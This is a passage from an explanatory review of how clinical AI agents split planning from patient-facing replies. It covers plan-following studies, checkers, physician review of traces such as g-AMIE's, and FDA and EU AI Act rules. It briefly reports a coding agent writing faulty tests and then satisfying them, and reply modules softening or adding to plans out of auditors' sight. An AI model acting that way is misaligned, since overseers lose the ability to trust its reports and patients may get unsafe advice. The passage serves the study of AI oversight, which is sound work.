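An auditor can only recognise an outdated plan if the trace shows which messages were in the planner's input. Developers could store each plan with the last message in that input. The auditor would then see that the message about the calf came one turn too late, and wouldn't mistake the error for bad clinical judgement.

### From plan to reply

Even when the plan is right, the reply can omit part of it, soften it or add to it. Additions are the hardest to notice because the reply can still include everything in the plan. For example, a reply might include the planned instruction to go to the emergency department but add that a painkiller should help in the meantime, which was not in the plan.

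The handover can also work well. Shah and colleagues describe a consultation about myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. The patient had to hold out both arms but lowered them too soon. The planner kept the test on its list of goals, and on the next turn the Talker asked the patient to hold the position for 30 seconds. This single example doesn't show how often the Talker carries out such goals.

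Researchers have measured plan-following mainly outside medicine. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans for tasks such as web browsing, software repair and simulated household chores, then carry out the tasks. A run counted as following the plan if the agent completed every checkable step in the stated order, even with other actions in between. The agents followed their plans in 12 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the type of task.

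The agents followed longer plans much less often. For the household chores, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. AMIE's sample plan for a pheochromocytoma has 14 items, but many of them could come in any order, so a clinical agent might do better than these figures suggest.

Following a plan can sometimes make an agent perform worse. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent whose standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, fix it and test the fix. All four models solved more problems with this plan than without one, but a plan missing one of these steps could be worse than no plan. The agent also solved some problems only when the researchers removed the plan, because with it the agent had written faulty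 tests to reproduce the fault and then tried to satisfy them.

A clinical agent could face the same conflict. The planner might recommend rest because it was never given the knee operation, while the language module, which received the patient's message, recommends going to hospital. That reply departs from the plan but may save the patient. An auditor who counted only departures from the plan would record it as a failure.

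A search found no clinical studies that measured how often a patient-facing module follows another module's plan in live conversations. In the closest study, *PSY-STEP*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) generated therapy conversations from ordered lists of actions and discarded any that skipped or misordered an action or showed poor therapeutic skill. They kept 68 per cent but don't report how many they discarded for each reason. Three mental health professionals rated a sample of the remaining conversations 4.89 out of 5 for carrying out the planned actions, a high score that is unsurprising after that filtering.

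The group then trained a counselling model on these conversations. It scored 4.69 out of 6 for its choice of therapeutic strategy with explicit planning and 3.15 without it. GPT-4o played the clients and graded the sessions, so the result is weak evidence about real patients. But it suggests that a plan can strongly influence the replies when developers train the model to use it.

### What the "1 per cent" in a therapy study means

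Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, seem to find the opposite. They report that guidance on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) shifted the behaviour of three language models by only about 1 per cent, although the models scored 75 to 90 per cent on exam questions about CBT.

For each message from a simulated client, the model received an analysis of the client's thoughts and emotions, related clinical terms and descriptions of three techniques. It could acknowledge the client's feelings, ask questions that help the client examine a belief, or offer another perspective. It drafted a reply for each technique, scored the drafts and sent the best one. The researchers compared this guided reply with an ordinary one, using a measure they call Protocol Leverage Force:

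F = w × Δ² ÷ (d + ε)

Here *w* is the weight the model gave to the chosen technique. The other quantities are based on distances in meaning between texts, calculated from their embeddings. Δ is the difference between the ordinary and guided replies' distances from the client's words. *d* is the distance between the guided reply and the model's typical ordinary replies, and ε is a small correction for how much those ordinary replies change when the prompt is reworded.

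If the ordinary reply is at a distance of 0.5 from the client's words and the guided reply is at 0.4, Δ is 0.1. With *w* at 0.5, *d* at 0.35 and ε at 0.05, F is 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 0.4 = 0.0125, or 1.25 per cent. The three models averaged between 1.18 and 1.34 per cent. The formula squares Δ, which is small, so even an obvious change gets a low score, and a score of 1 per cent doesn't mean that guidance changed one reply in a hundred. In one published example, guidance turned a short lecture about blind spots into a question about feedback the client had received, and F was 1.6 per cent.

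The measure has two other oddities. Squaring Δ removes its sign, so a reply that moves away from the client's words scores the same as one that moves equally far towards them. And the measure is meant to show how far guidance shifts a model from its default behaviour, but because *d* is in the denominator, a guided reply that differs more from the model's usual replies scores lower for the same Δ.

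The counts of chosen techniques are easier to interpret. Mistral acknowledged feelings in 90 of 140 turns and GPT-OSS in 115, which supports the group's claim that models favour this technique. But Gemma 3 chose questions in 109 of 140 turns, so the claim doesn't hold for all three. The guidance was also part of a single model's prompt, so the study shows how a model applies instructions but doesn't show whether a language module follows a separate planner.

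### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to have a program control the order of the steps. In tests by Oota and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 completed 48 per cent of the household chores when the plan was only part of its prompt. It completed 56 per cent when a program made it work through a fixed plan, and 63 per cent when it could also revise the remaining steps. The best result, 92 per cent, came from trying several plans and choosing the best attempt, which a clinic can't do with a patient. Even with the fixed plan, the agent finished every step within its budget in only 59 per cent of the tasks.

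A program can also enforce the order of stages more loosely. *DeepSAGE* (2026) describes one version of a counselling system in which the program blocks jumps backwards or over several stages, but the language model decides when the client is ready to move on. A simpler measure is to repeat the plan. When Liu and colleagues inserted it into the coding agent's prompt every five steps, all four models solved more problems. The reminders take up space in the prompt and would also reinforce an outdated plan.

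Fixed templates give the most control over wording, because a clinic can approve "Go to the emergency department now" once and know exactly what every patient will read. But patients ask questions that no template covers. *CLARITY* follows a script and switches to a free-text module when the patient departs from it, which brings back the risk the script was meant to remove.

Some "templates" don't fix the exact wording of the reply. In *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), a planner picks one of ten strategies and one of six types of question, and a language model that also sees the whole conversation writes the reply. The main results show how closely the replies resemble reference texts, so a reply could score well even if it asks a different type of question from the one the planner chose.

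Structured outputs make the language module fill in required fields, such as the level of urgency and the warning signs it has mentioned. *Answer Engineering* (2026) notes that this prevents the module from skipping mandatory steps only if developers can write those steps into the format. A correct format also doesn't guarantee correct content. In the study by Singh and colleagues, about 96 per cent of the forms had a valid format, but they kept only about three-quarters of the facts.

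A checker could also compare each reply with the plan before the patient sees it. AMIE's dialogue agent already revises its drafts against a list of criteria, but a model that misread the plan while writing may misread it again while checking. An independent checker needs plans specific enough to check. Oota and colleagues' automatic checker agreed only modestly with human judges about whether an agent had followed its whole plan (kappa 0.31 to 0.34), and two human judges agreed with each other about as little (0.35). Liu and colleagues asked the simpler question of which phase a single action belonged to, and agreement was almost perfect (0.99). "Tell the patient to go to hospital now" is therefore a better plan item than "address the risk of a clot".

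A checker can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 replies leave out something vital, and the checker catches 16 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the good replies. It raises 65 alarms, of which 49 are false. If a clinician has to review each one, patients wait longer and the clinician may start to approve replies without reading them closely. The checker also can't detect that the plan is wrong, so it would approve a reply that accurately passes on mistaken advice to rest.

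### How much should the modules tell each other?

These remedies all involve the same trade-off. A language module that receives only the plan's instructions has little basis for making its own decisions, and an auditor can read everything it received. But it may ask about recent surgery just after the patient has described a knee operation, or fail to answer a patient who asks whether it is safe to fly home tomorrow. If the module also receives the conversation, it can avoid both problems and may detect that the plan is out of date. However, it can then also make its own decisions, and the auditor can't tell whether its advice came from the plan.

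A planner that is itself a language model can read the original conversation alongside the extracted facts. In Singh and colleagues' tests, overall accuracy was 53.1 per cent with the extracted facts alone and 58.3 per cent with both. But the patient's way of talking regained some influence, and the gap between the voices grew from 4.9 to 6.5 points. The list of extracted facts also stops being a complete record of what the planner used.

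The planner can then send back much less than it received. I think this arrangement is more promising for urgent advice, because losing a fact does the most damage before the decision, while rewording an instruction does the most damage after it. A program could insert the approved sentence about the emergency department, and the language module could write the rest. The checker would still have to check the whole message, because following the instruction with "but it's probably nothing" would undermine it.

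A decision program that works only with coded findings can't read the original conversation. Developers could have the language module search the whole conversation for findings the program hasn't received and ask the patient to confirm them: "You mentioned that your calf aches. Is that still the case?" This adds a question, and the module could still miss the calf pain. But if the patient says yes, the program can use the finding, and an auditor can trace it to the patient's answer.

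## Can clinicians and auditors catch errors by reading the record?

A record of how an agent reached its advice protects patients only if someone reads it and notices the errors. A clinician might have a few minutes per case to read it before the advice goes out. An auditor usually reads it afterwards and has more time, but may have hundreds of cases to review.

### Trusting a trace and checking it

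In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians trust a model more when they can see it using tools. Three US physicians judged answers to 315 cases with images, mostly from exams, textbooks and journal quizzes, that called for a diagnosis, a treatment or a laboratory test. OpenAI's o3 answered every case twice, once with tools such as literature search and image analysis and once without. An older model, GPT-4o, gave answers without reasoning. The physicians compared the two o3 traces and ranked all three answers without knowing which model had produced each one.

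They preferred the trace with tools in 265 cases (84 per cent), most often for treatment (90 per cent) and least often for diagnosis (79 per cent). The most common reason, in 45 per cent of those cases, was that the model cited literature or guidelines. One patient had a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. With tools, it searched for the drug's safety in asthma, found a guideline against using it and switched to verapamil, the correct answer. A physician who read that trace could check the model's reason for switching by opening the guideline.

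But the model with tools was right in only 34.9 per cent of the cases, or about 110. Even if the physicians preferred its trace in all 110, at least 155 of the 265 preferred traces led to a wrong answer. Their preference was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They may still have noticed some of these errors, because they could find one trace more trustworthy than the other and still doubt its answer.

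The physicians also ranked the model's answer first in 49 of the 205 cases where it was wrong, which Yan and colleagues call over-reliance. That figure is hard to interpret because the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even when all three were wrong. The researchers never asked them to find a mistake.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the model's tool use. The tools raised the model's accuracy from about 22 to 35 per cent, so the physicians may simply have preferred better reasoning. A cleaner test would show physicians the same answer with and without the record of tool use. Yan and colleagues chose o3 because the interfaces of newer models hide these details, so clinicians who use newer products may have less to inspect.

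### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether physicians catch errors. It tested CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. 46 physicians each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

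Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They always saw CORA's answer together with its sources, so the study can't show how much the sources contributed. But how physicians responded to CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it:

| When CORA and the physician disagreed | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
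|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong: physician kept their own right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on the sources was sensible on average. CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most of the physicians found a supporting source, and on 66 per cent of the others. But physicians who relied on the sources had little protection when one appeared to support a wrong answer.

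The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting sources at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, physicians who opened a source did not reliably catch the mistake.

A cited guideline can be real and accurately described but still not apply to the patient. Suppose the plan for our patient with fever and painful breathing recommends rest and cites a guideline on treating influenza at home. A clinician who opens the guideline will find that it does recommend rest for influenza, but may then forget to ask whether the patient has influenza.

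Text explanations can have a similar effect, at least on people without medical training. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin lesions from images with an AI's help. When the AI was right, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with an explanation and by 14.6 per cent with the AI's answer alone. Explanations also often made them more confident in wrong answers.

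If those figures are percentage points, lay people gain from the explained advice only when the AI is right more than about 61 per cent of the time (21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1)). The developers of most diagnostic systems would claim higher accuracy than that. But an agent's accuracy on dangerous, uncommon conditions can be far below its average, and an explanation would then make its mistakes more persuasive, so giving patients the plan to read is a weak safeguard.

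The physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7 per cent with explanations and by 25.8 per cent with the AI's answer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right, which could help a physician decide when to ask a colleague.

How clinicians read may matter as much as what the record contains. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched and interviewed 12 clinicians as they worked through complex cases. With ordinary chat answers, the clinicians tended to scan for one detail that confirmed their view and then move on. They compared and criticised the AI's reasoning more when a screen laid it out visually. The study is small and didn't count errors, but it suggests that clinicians may not check a plan closely when it is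 written as a long paragraph.

### A physician between the plan and the patient

Google has tested a system that requires review. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which takes the patient's history but may not give individual medical advice. According to Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, the restriction exists because individual diagnoses and treatment plans are regulated activities that a licensed professional must approve.

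One agent questions the patient, forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks further questions to test it, and summarises the conversation so that the patient can correct any errors. A second agent screens every reply for medical advice and can rewrite the reply up to three times. A third writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later sees the conversation, note and message on one screen. They can edit the note and message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

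In the trial, actors played 60 scenarios with g-AMIE, with early-career physicians, and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. All three had to withhold advice in the same way. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the resulting notes without knowing who had taken the history. Other physicians then rated the results.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40 per cent less physician time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times came from an earlier study, so the saving is approximate. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were much longer. In interviews, reviewers described the editing as mentally demanding.

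Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewers consistently corrected invented details and often added tests or more urgent care. In one case, a woman with stomach pain mentioned near the end of the conversation that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of internal bleeding. G-AMIE's plan included an urgent endoscopy, and the reviewer added that she should go to hospital if the vomiting returned before then.

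The reviewers also missed errors and introduced new ones. They approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Independent physicians judged that the reviewers had not edited the message appropriately in 26 scenarios. Edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in four scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left it unchanged in 43.

This may be partly because g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 82 per cent of scenarios, which left little room for improvement. The reviewers also had no special training for the task, and physicians can disagree about what a good edit is. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat a physician's approval as proof that the plan is sound.

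Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting the justification for its diagnoses. This may make a note easier for the next clinician to use, but it removes the part an auditor would want most. A clinic that uses such a system should keep the original note alongside the edited version.

Delayed review also creates a risk that patients who need urgent care will wait for it. When the woman described the coffee-ground vomit, g-AMIE told her that it could be significant and that she would receive instructions by email after a doctor had reviewed her case. It could not tell her to go to hospital, because that would have been individual advice. Our patient with a possible embolism could finish a similar conversation late in the evening and wait until morning. The reviewers also wanted more options, such as phoning the patient or calling an ambulance.

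The trial didn't measure what share of g-AMIE's errors the reviewers caught, because the researchers had not planted any known errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added mistakes to some of 200 ordinary radiology reports. Senior radiologists found 89 per cent of the mistakes, less senior ones 80 per cent and GPT-4 83 per cent.

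Researchers could do the same with an agent's plans. They could remove the knee operation from some, soften the urgency in others, and count how many of these changes clinicians notice with and without the trace. Clinicians would probably catch a larger share of errors in such a test than in routine work, where errors are rarer and readers are not looking for them.

### What an auditor needs

Suppose our patient went home with an undiagnosed clot, and an auditor has to find out why. The auditor needs to do four things:

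- reconstruct what each module received, including any guidelines it retrieved
- attribute the error to a module
- replay the case to see whether the error happens again
- change one fact, such as the knee operation, and see whether the advice changes

The three designs differ in how far they allow this:

| Task | End-to-end generation | One model plans, another writes | Strict separation |
|---|---|---|---|
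| Reconstruct the inputs | Yes, if the developer stores the full input | Yes, if the developer stores each module's input | Yes, if the developer stores each module's input and the coded findings |
| Attribute the error | Hard, because there is no intermediate output to compare | Often possible by comparing the conversation, plan and reply | Possible down to a single finding, number or rule |
| Replay the case | Results may vary | Results may vary, but each module can run separately | The decision repeats exactly, while the language steps may vary |
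| Change a fact | Needs many runs | Needs many runs, but shows whether the plan or only the wording changed | Needs one recalculation if the fact is already coded |

The first task depends more on the developer's diligence than on the design, since a developer can store every input to a single model but fail to store the inputs to a planner.

Replaying a case may not reproduce an error, because a language model's advice can vary from run to run. If an agent misses the embolism in one of every five runs on the same conversation, a single replay would not show the error 80 per cent of the time, and the auditor might wrongly blame something else. Ten replays would show it at least once about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

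The auditor also needs the same version of the model, with the same prompt and settings. Even researchers often fail to record these details. Yi and colleagues cite a review of 246 radiology studies that used language models, only 27.6 per cent of which reported the exact model version. If a company has replaced or withdrawn the model, an auditor can still read the trace but can no longer experiment on the system that produced it. A decision program is much easier to preserve, because a clinic can store the code and its table of probabilities.

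An auditor must also be able to trust that nobody has altered the record. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes recording every data flow and decision in a ledger that reveals tampering. It also calls for modules that developers can test independently, with no hidden dependencies. The ledger would reveal whether a company had added the knee operation to the planner's input after a lawsuit began, but not whether a recorded explanation was faithful.

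### Do the logs help anyone find a mistake?

Developers often describe their logs as auditable without testing whether anyone can use them for an audit. One example is SAGE, an agent that plans stereotactic radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a single large dose of radiation to a brain tumour. In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning*, Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025) tested it on 41 patients' records. A language model adjusts the planning software's settings, the software calculates the dose, and the model tries again, up to ten times. A medical physicist then accepts the plan or sends it back with a request to fit the dose more closely to the tumour.

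Nusrat and colleagues compared a model that writes out its reasoning with one that does not. On the main measures, the reasoning model's plans did not differ significantly from those of human planners. Its logs contained 457 instances of checking a limit in advance, compared with none for the other model, and 609 instances of weighing one goal against another, compared with seven. The researchers conclude that the traces "serve as auditable logs".

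The researchers counted these instances mainly with a program that searched for words and phrases, such as "first" and "next" for breaking down a problem, "instead" for self-correction and "balance" for weighing goals. They checked a tenth of the classifications by hand. The counts show that one model wrote in a more deliberative style, but they don't show that its text explained its choices or that a physicist with the log would find more mistakes than one without it.

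The physicist had a better check than reading the log. The planning software calculates how much radiation the tumour and each nearby organ would receive, and the physicist accepted plans that met the numerical limits. This check works even if every sentence in the log is false. Few diagnostic agents have an equivalent, because no program can calculate from a conversation whether the patient has a clot.

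One result also shows that the logs may explain little. The reasoning model's plans gave a lower dose than the human plans to the right cochlea, part of the inner ear, but not to the left. Nusrat and colleagues could not explain the difference even with the complete logs. They suggest it may be due to tumour positions, beam angles or chance. An individual log might not reveal a pattern across 41 patients, but finding such patterns is a large part of an auditor's work.

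*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for writing AI workflows with more rigorous logging. Each step receives only the inputs that the plan explicitly passes to it. If one step summarises a patient's record and passes on only the summary, the next step can't use anything else in the record. The system stores every intermediate result, gives each step a number such as 1.3.2, and marks which steps use a language model and which only move or rearrange data.

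If the summary omitted the knee operation, the auditor using NormCode could open the next step and see from its exact input that the planner never received that information. NormCode can also translate a workflow into ordinary English, so a clinician could review the sequence of steps before anyone uses it. But it doesn't show why a language model reached its conclusion within a step.

Guan and colleagues tested NormCode on two tasks, neither of them medical. It ran the workflow that translates instructions into NormCode, and it added numbers of up to 150 digits without error. Ordinary computer code did the arithmetic, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well the system would control a language model's judgements. The researchers leave studies with clinicians and other experts to future work. NormCode also makes programs harder to read, since a ten-line program can become a 30-line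 plan. A clinical workflow with dozens of steps might be fully recorded and still be too long for a busy reviewer to read.

Neither project tested whether reading the record helps people catch errors, though a modest experiment could do so. Researchers could give two groups of auditors the same failed cases, providing one group with the full log and the other with only the conversation and the reply. They could compare how many causes each group identified, how long it took and how often it blamed the wrong module.

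### Are several agents harder to trace than one?

Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Systems*, coined the term "compound opacity" for the idea that interacting agents are harder to understand than the same agents on their own. A radiologist using a single model can compare its output with the image and judge whether the output is right. If nine agents exchange information before a report appears, the radiologist may not know which agent introduced a mistake or which others relied on it.

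Yi and colleagues describe a nine-agent design from the Mayo Clinic for patients with serious injuries. Different agents choose the scan, set its priority, look for bleeding, write the report and alert the clinician. An auditor has eight handovers to examine if each agent passes its work only to the next, but 36 if every pair of agents can communicate. An auditor with a 95 per cent chance of judging each handover correctly would judge all eight correctly about 66 per cent of the time (0.95⁸), and all 36 only about 16 per cent of the time (0.95³⁶).

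The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Salehi and colleagues call their analysis mainly conceptual and acknowledge that their scenarios don't come from a systematic study of real failures. Yi and colleagues add that nobody has a way to measure compound opacity. Zhu and colleagues' audit of simulated case conferences is evidence against the argument in one respect, because the agents' separate statements let the auditors see where a correct minority view disappeared.

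Adding a module can make a system easier or harder to audit. The module creates another readable output, which helps an auditor as long as the modules work in a fixed order and the developer records everything that passes between them. Auditing gets harder when agents share a memory that any of them can change, repeat their discussion many times or pass along text that nobody stores. A planner and a language module with one recorded plan between them are therefore very different from the systems that worry Salehi and colleagues. The version of AMIE that replies while its planner is still working is somewhat more like those systems, because an auditor has to establish which plan was current at each reply.

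### What US law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Under a law that Congress passed in 2016, clinical decision support software falls outside the device rules if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a guideline.
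- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. For the fourth condition, it recommends a plain-language account of the patient information the software used, how the software works and what evidence supports it. This condition is hard to meet for software used in urgent decisions, because a clinician may not have time for an independent review.

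An agent that gives its advice directly to our patient fails the third condition, however clear its plan is. The exemption is relevant only when the reader is a professional, as with g-AMIE's notes. A decoupled trace would then supply part of what the fourth condition requires. It could list the findings behind the recommendation, cite the relevant guideline and, under strict separation, include the whole calculation. Developers have to provide a separate description of the data they used to build the system and how well it performed in clinical tests, because the trace would not cover either.

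The condition concerns whether a clinician can review the basis for the advice, so a system could meet it even if clinicians who review that basis miss the errors. CORA gave physicians linked sources to review, but most of those who saw apparent support for a wrong answer abandoned their own correct one. It is also unclear how the condition applies to a model's written reasons. A clinician can check these against medical knowledge even if they don't reflect how the system produced its advice, but would then be reviewing only a justification for that advice.

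Software that fails the conditions may still reach patients, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. Yi and colleagues point out that the FDA designed its usual routes to market for software that stays the same after clearance, whereas a new prompt can change an agent's behaviour without retraining. Strict separation helps because a developer can freeze the decision program and show regulators exactly what changed in each new version. However, an update to the language module could still alter the findings the program receives.

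### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for triaging emergency patients and most medical-device software that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Three of the duties bear directly on the record:

| Duty | What a decoupled trace could contribute | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
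| Logging: the system automatically records events while it operates | Each module's inputs, plans and outputs, with times and versions | Secure storage, generally for at least six months |
| Transparency: a clinic gets enough information to interpret and use the output properly | The findings and reasons in an individual case | Instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks |
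| Human oversight: people can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | A point where someone can hold back a plan before the patient receives it | Staff with the training, time and authority to do so |

None of these duties requires a separate decision module. A developer could log the messages, settings and versions of a single model and give the clinic thorough instructions. Guan and colleagues write that NormCode's audit trail satisfies requirements like those in the Act, but a detailed log can meet only the record-keeping requirements. Kang and colleagues note that the Act focuses mostly on individual AI systems, not on interactions among several. A hospital that connects a planner from one company to a language module from another may therefore have to work out who is responsible for the handover.

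The Act originally scheduled the high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026 for systems such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On either timetable, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Since August 2026, a simpler rule has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Telling our patient that the adviser is a machine satisfies this rule, even if the patient is not told why it recommended rest.

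The oversight duty requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The reliance studies suggest that this is hard to achieve with a trace alone. A clinic could train overseers on old cases, some with planted errors, and measure how many errors they catch. Stored plans would make these exercises easy to prepare, because a trainer could delete the knee operation from one plan, leave everything else unchanged and see who asks about it.
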